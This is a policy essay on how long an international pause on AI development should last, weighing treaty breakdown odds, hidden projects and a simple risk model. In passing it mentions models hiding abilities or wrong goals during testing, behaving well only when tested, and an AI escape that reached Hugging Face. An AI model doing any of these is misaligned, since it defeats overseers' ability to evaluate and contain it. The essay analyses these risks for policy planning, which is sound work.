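Plan A starts with a halt around 2030, followed by a much longer pause from 2035, when AI systems match top human experts. Astral Codex Ten explains that these systems would be similar enough to today's for existing alignment methods to work reasonably well. If the methods failed, guarded data centres could still contain the AIs, though they could not contain a superintelligence.

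The benefit of waiting this long is a huge workforce of AI researchers. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed could solve it in a few years.

The danger is that governments will stop too late. Plan A estimates that in an open race only two months would separate expert-level AI from superintelligence. If governments needed a month to test a new system and another to agree on what the results meant, they could miss their chance to stop. A model might also hide some of its abilities during the tests. Plan A calls for several years of slow, monitored progress first, so a two-month mistake would matter much less.

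Expert level is therefore a reasonable point for a second pause but a poor one for the first, which should start shortly before AI can automate its own research. Nobody can identify that point exactly, but stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. Some of the governments' safety research will be less relevant if they stop six months early, whereas an intelligence explosion may already have begun if they stop six months late.

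### Pausing for no longer than one's lead

A country or company that pauses alone can stay ahead only if it resumes before its rivals catch up. If America were two years ahead of China, it could pause for a little under two years and still be ahead. Some advocates call this a surgical pause. The roadmap would reserve part of the lead, because the company will also need time to develop later systems safely. A company that was six months ahead and reserved a third of its lead could pause for four months.

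The time available therefore depends on how many rivals cooperate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) allows about ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if only the American government acts, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect that if America and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country or company would probably catch up in a couple of years. How long a pause can last under an agreement therefore depends on the members' lead over the strongest party outside it.

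A hidden project is also outside the agreement, and nobody knows how far behind it is. Governments would have to estimate its position from how many chips are missing and how fast methods improve. On the earlier calculation, a hidden project might catch up with a frozen frontier in about three to five years. Someone who applied the lead rule here would plan a pause of two to four years and keep the rest of the lead in reserve.

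### A decade or several

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Kokotajlo gives two reasons why a few months would be too short. An AI system that has learned the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer has to, so ordinary testing might not reveal the failure in time. Developers may also go through several new designs on the way to superintelligence, with each having problems that force them to stop and restart a training run.

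There are also reasons for Plan A not to take much longer. The deal could collapse, and hidden projects could grow. Astral Codex Ten points out that the world also faces dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As alignment research makes AI safer, these dangers make up more of the total risk of waiting. According to the essay, this reasoning would justify a delay of decades but not centuries.

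Plan A's decade includes two pauses. The first is short and ends in the early 2030s. Systems then become steadily more capable until the long pause begins in 2035. Someone can therefore accept the decade-long timeline and still want the first pause to be short.

In the AI Futures Project discussion, some participants wanted a pause of at least 25 years. One of them wanted time to make people more intelligent, probably by genetic methods, and would leave alignment to these smarter successors. This participant feared that people today might be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

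One of the plan's authors replied that it would take at least 40 years to greatly raise intelligence across the population, even if everything went quickly. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence, and build it faster. The author agreed that a few decades could help in other ways, such as by giving people time to develop trustworthy lie detectors or improve public debate.

The disagreement over the pause's length is largely about who will solve alignment. People who expect AI systems to do most of the work see little benefit in extending it to a fourth or fifth decade. Those who don't trust AI to help think the pause, and the agreement behind it, must last long enough for humans to do the work.

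### The chance that the deal breaks down

Romeo Dean reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying within ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure from the project's analysis as roughly 48%. If the risk is the same every year, 50% in ten years means 6.7% a year, since

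0.933^10 ≈ 0.5

Arms control provides a rough check. The table lists seven well-known nuclear agreements and the number of years until each ended, until a main party suspended it, or until 2026.

| Agreement | Took effect | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Still in force | 56 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | America withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | America withdrew in 2019 | 31 |
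| START I | 1994 | Expired on schedule in 2009 | 15 |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994 | Collapsed in 2002 | 8 |
| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | America withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

Five of the seven treaties broke down over a combined 154 years, a rate of about 3% a year, or 28% in ten years. Excluding the Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the rate to about 5% a year, or 40% in ten years. The Plan A estimate is more pessimistic than either, but it also includes serious decay short of collapse. Some of these treaties had decayed before they ended. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the missile treaty, five years before withdrawing from it.

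An AI agreement would probably be harder to keep than most of these, because it would restrict an extremely profitable industry and a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. There is also little relevant experience with China, which has never joined an agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026).

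The record is more encouraging if one looks at the agreements as a series. *The Potential Extension of New START*, from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, counts New START as the seventh strategic arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. When it was about to expire in February 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) warned that the two countries had not faced an extended period without formal limits since 1972. Diplomats had replaced most of the treaties that lapsed. They might do the same with an AI agreement, but negotiations can take years, and an AI race might be over in months.

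The risk may vary from year to year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the scenario's deal becomes more stable once lie detectors work well, because anyone who refuses a test needs an excuse. If so, the early years would be the most dangerous. But Gan's model, in which monitoring costs rise as compute grows, implies that the danger increases with time.

### The chance that a hidden project overtakes

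Dean's 20% estimate for Plan A, mentioned earlier, includes cases where a hidden project only comes close enough to force the monitored ones to act. The AI Futures Project gives less than 10% for the branch of its scenario in which China tries a hidden project, because it would have to stay hidden and advance fast enough. The estimates are compatible, since a hidden project could force the others to hurry without winning.

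Dean estimates that a breakdown accounts for about twice as much of the danger as a hidden project overtaking. He thinks a breakdown would have slightly better results, by a factor of about 1.3, but is two and a half times as likely.

The two risks are also connected. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The suspicion was enough to end the Agreed Framework within months, even though the North had no bomb made from that uranium at the time. A hidden AI project could similarly destroy an agreement long before the project produced anything dangerous.

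A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could benefit from Plan A whether or not a secret project succeeded, because the deal would slow America down. If so, a weak hidden project's low chance of success would not be much of a deterrent to running one.

### The cost of delayed benefits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

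His simplest model asks whether building superintelligence immediately would increase the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, mainly because the gain in lifespan is so large. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

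When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The longest delays are best when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

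The model counts only people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom has argued in earlier work. Life expectancy is a questionable guide even for people alive today. By that measure, killing 97% of them would be an improvement if the remaining 3% could then live slightly longer than 1,400 years. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's wishes, and that a social planner would be deciding for everyone.

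How much people lose by waiting also depends on when the pause starts. If it starts once AI systems reach expert level, those systems would already be developing medicines, so people would lose less than if governments had stopped all progress in 2026.

### How well governments use the time

Dean argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect measure of its value. He gives these rough odds of a great future:

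| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform limits on compute, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

On these figures, governments would gain 30 percentage points from a crude ten-year slowdown and another 45 from running it well for the same length of time. In the better version, researchers study systems similar to the ones they will have to align, get a lot of help from AI, and use safer methods that need more chips. A uniform limit would restrict safety research as much as any other research.

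The 95% figure applies only if events follow Plan A's scenario, in which the deal survives. If the deal had a 50% chance of breaking down, and a breakdown cut the odds to the 20% Dean gives for no slowdown, the overall chance of a great future would be about 58% for the well-run version and 35% for the crude one. Dean thinks a poorly governed slowdown could even leave the world worse off, by using up political support and a country's lead while chips accumulated. All of these odds are personal judgements, but they suggest that governments should not accept a long pause merely because it is long.

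### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the length of a pause affects these risks. The chance of breakdown comes from the Plan A estimate, and the other numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research during a pause of T years reduces the risk at restart to

0.5e^(−T/3)

The risk would then be about 18% after three years and 9% after five. The deal fails at a steady rate of 0.069 a year, which gives an even chance of failure within ten years. If it fails, the risk of catastrophe is 60%, higher than if there had been no pause, because the race resumes with more chips. The total risk for a planned pause of T years is

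0.6(1 − e^(−0.069T)) + 0.5e^(−T/3) × e^(−0.069T)

The first term is the risk from a failed deal, and the second is the risk from restarting as planned. The table shows the total risk and how it changes if hidden rivals double the failure rate.

| Planned pause | Total risk | Total risk if failure is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 37% | 39% |
| 3 years | 26% | 32% |
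| 5 years | 24% | 35% |
| 10 years | 31% | 45% |
| 20 years | 45% | 56% |

The total is lowest for a pause of about 4.7 years, but any length from three to seven years is almost as good. With twice the failure rate, the best length falls to about 3.1 years. Bostrom's point about daily deaths makes less difference. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, counting those that occur during the delay would shorten the best pause by about five months.

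The best length for the pause depends more on the assumed speed of safety research. If research reduced the risk three times as fast, so that the 3 in the formula became a 1, the best pause would be about 2.6 years. If research were slower and the 3 became a 10, the best pause would be about seven years. If the 3 became a 100, there would be no point in pausing. Bostrom found the same pattern.

The model may also overstate the risk after a failed deal, because it assumes that the world learns nothing useful from a pause that ends early. If several years of research and better monitoring halved that risk, to 30%, the best pause would last about 6.8 years. If a failed pause were no worse than a planned restart, the model would give no reason to set an end date.

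### Slower algorithms and a shorter pause

The model also shows why someone pessimistic about detection might want both slower algorithms and a shorter pause. Suppose that hidden rivals double the failure rate, as in the last column of the table, and that slower algorithmic progress would halve the extra danger they cause. Slowing algorithms would then cut the total risk from 32% to 29%, and the best pause would be about 3.8 years. That is still shorter than the 4.7 years that someone who wasn't worried about hidden projects would choose.

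A hidden project would pose little threat at first and become more dangerous later. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, the project in the earlier calculation would catch up after 3.0 years, or after 5.9 years if regulators halved the pace of progress. If the failure rate doubled only when the project caught up, the best pause would be 3.1 years without the slowdown and 4.7 years with it. Slowing algorithmic progress would therefore make a longer pause safe, though not an unlimited one.

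The chance of having found the project also grows over the years, which favours waiting. But finding it late in a pause is much less useful if the project has already caught up.

### Dates and conditions

Governments could set an end date for a pause in advance or continue the pause until they had met certain conditions. A fixed date is easier to negotiate because each country knows how much time it is giving up. But diplomats would have to choose the date before anyone knew how the research would go, and each country could spend the last months preparing to race as soon as the pause ended.

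The natural condition for ending a first pause is that verification works. Inspectors could test this by secretly moving some chips or starting a forbidden training run in a known data centre, then checking whether the monitoring system detected it. Setting only an end date could be dangerous, because if a one-year pause ended before the equipment was ready, companies would resume training without reliable checks. Friedman writes that the Plan A project's own assessment found that core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule.

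Before restarting, developers might have to produce a safety case, an evidence-based argument that their next system would be safe. Mowshowitz likes this idea but admits it is harder to implement than simpler limits. Passing a fixed set of tests would be weaker evidence, because a model could learn to behave well only during the tests.

Someone would still have to decide whether the conditions had been met, so the complaint that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes applies here too. If both governments had to approve a restart, either could prolong the pause indefinitely, but if only one had to, the government that wanted to restart sooner would end the pause for both.

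A compromise would be to set both conditions and a date on which the parties must decide what to do next. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked this way. It took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites it as a precedent. An AI agreement would need a much earlier review, perhaps after two or three years. Credible evidence of a hidden project could bring the review forward, but it should not end the pause automatically, because false alarms may be common.

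The timing of a pause matters most while the agreement is fragile. In Plan A's final stage, AIs that people have good reason to trust would control the most dangerous weapons, and waiting would be much less risky. Astral Codex Ten says that if those AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should wait.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI briefly halted some of its work in August and September 2026. In August, Mowshowitz reported that the company had invoked its "critical" threshold for a new model, Astra, locked the model down and taken some extra precautions. It was also deliberately slowing development.

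This shows that a leading company can hold back some of its work without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals. It also suggests that, after an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, a company could resume once outsiders had confirmed that its test systems were sealed off. That is easier to check than whether a model has the right goals. A halt of a few weeks also uses up only a small part of a six-month lead.

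We can learn much less from OpenAI's halts about a long pause between rival countries. OpenAI's competitors did not have to stop, no foreign government had to confirm that OpenAI had stopped, and OpenAI did not have to give up its competitive position. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was not interested in an extended pause and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to push for an early release of Astra.

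Governments could still use short halts as practice for an agreement. They could ask every large company to stop training for a week while inspectors checked whether network traffic in the data centres changed as expected. This would test how well governments could monitor known sites, but a secret laboratory could keep working throughout.
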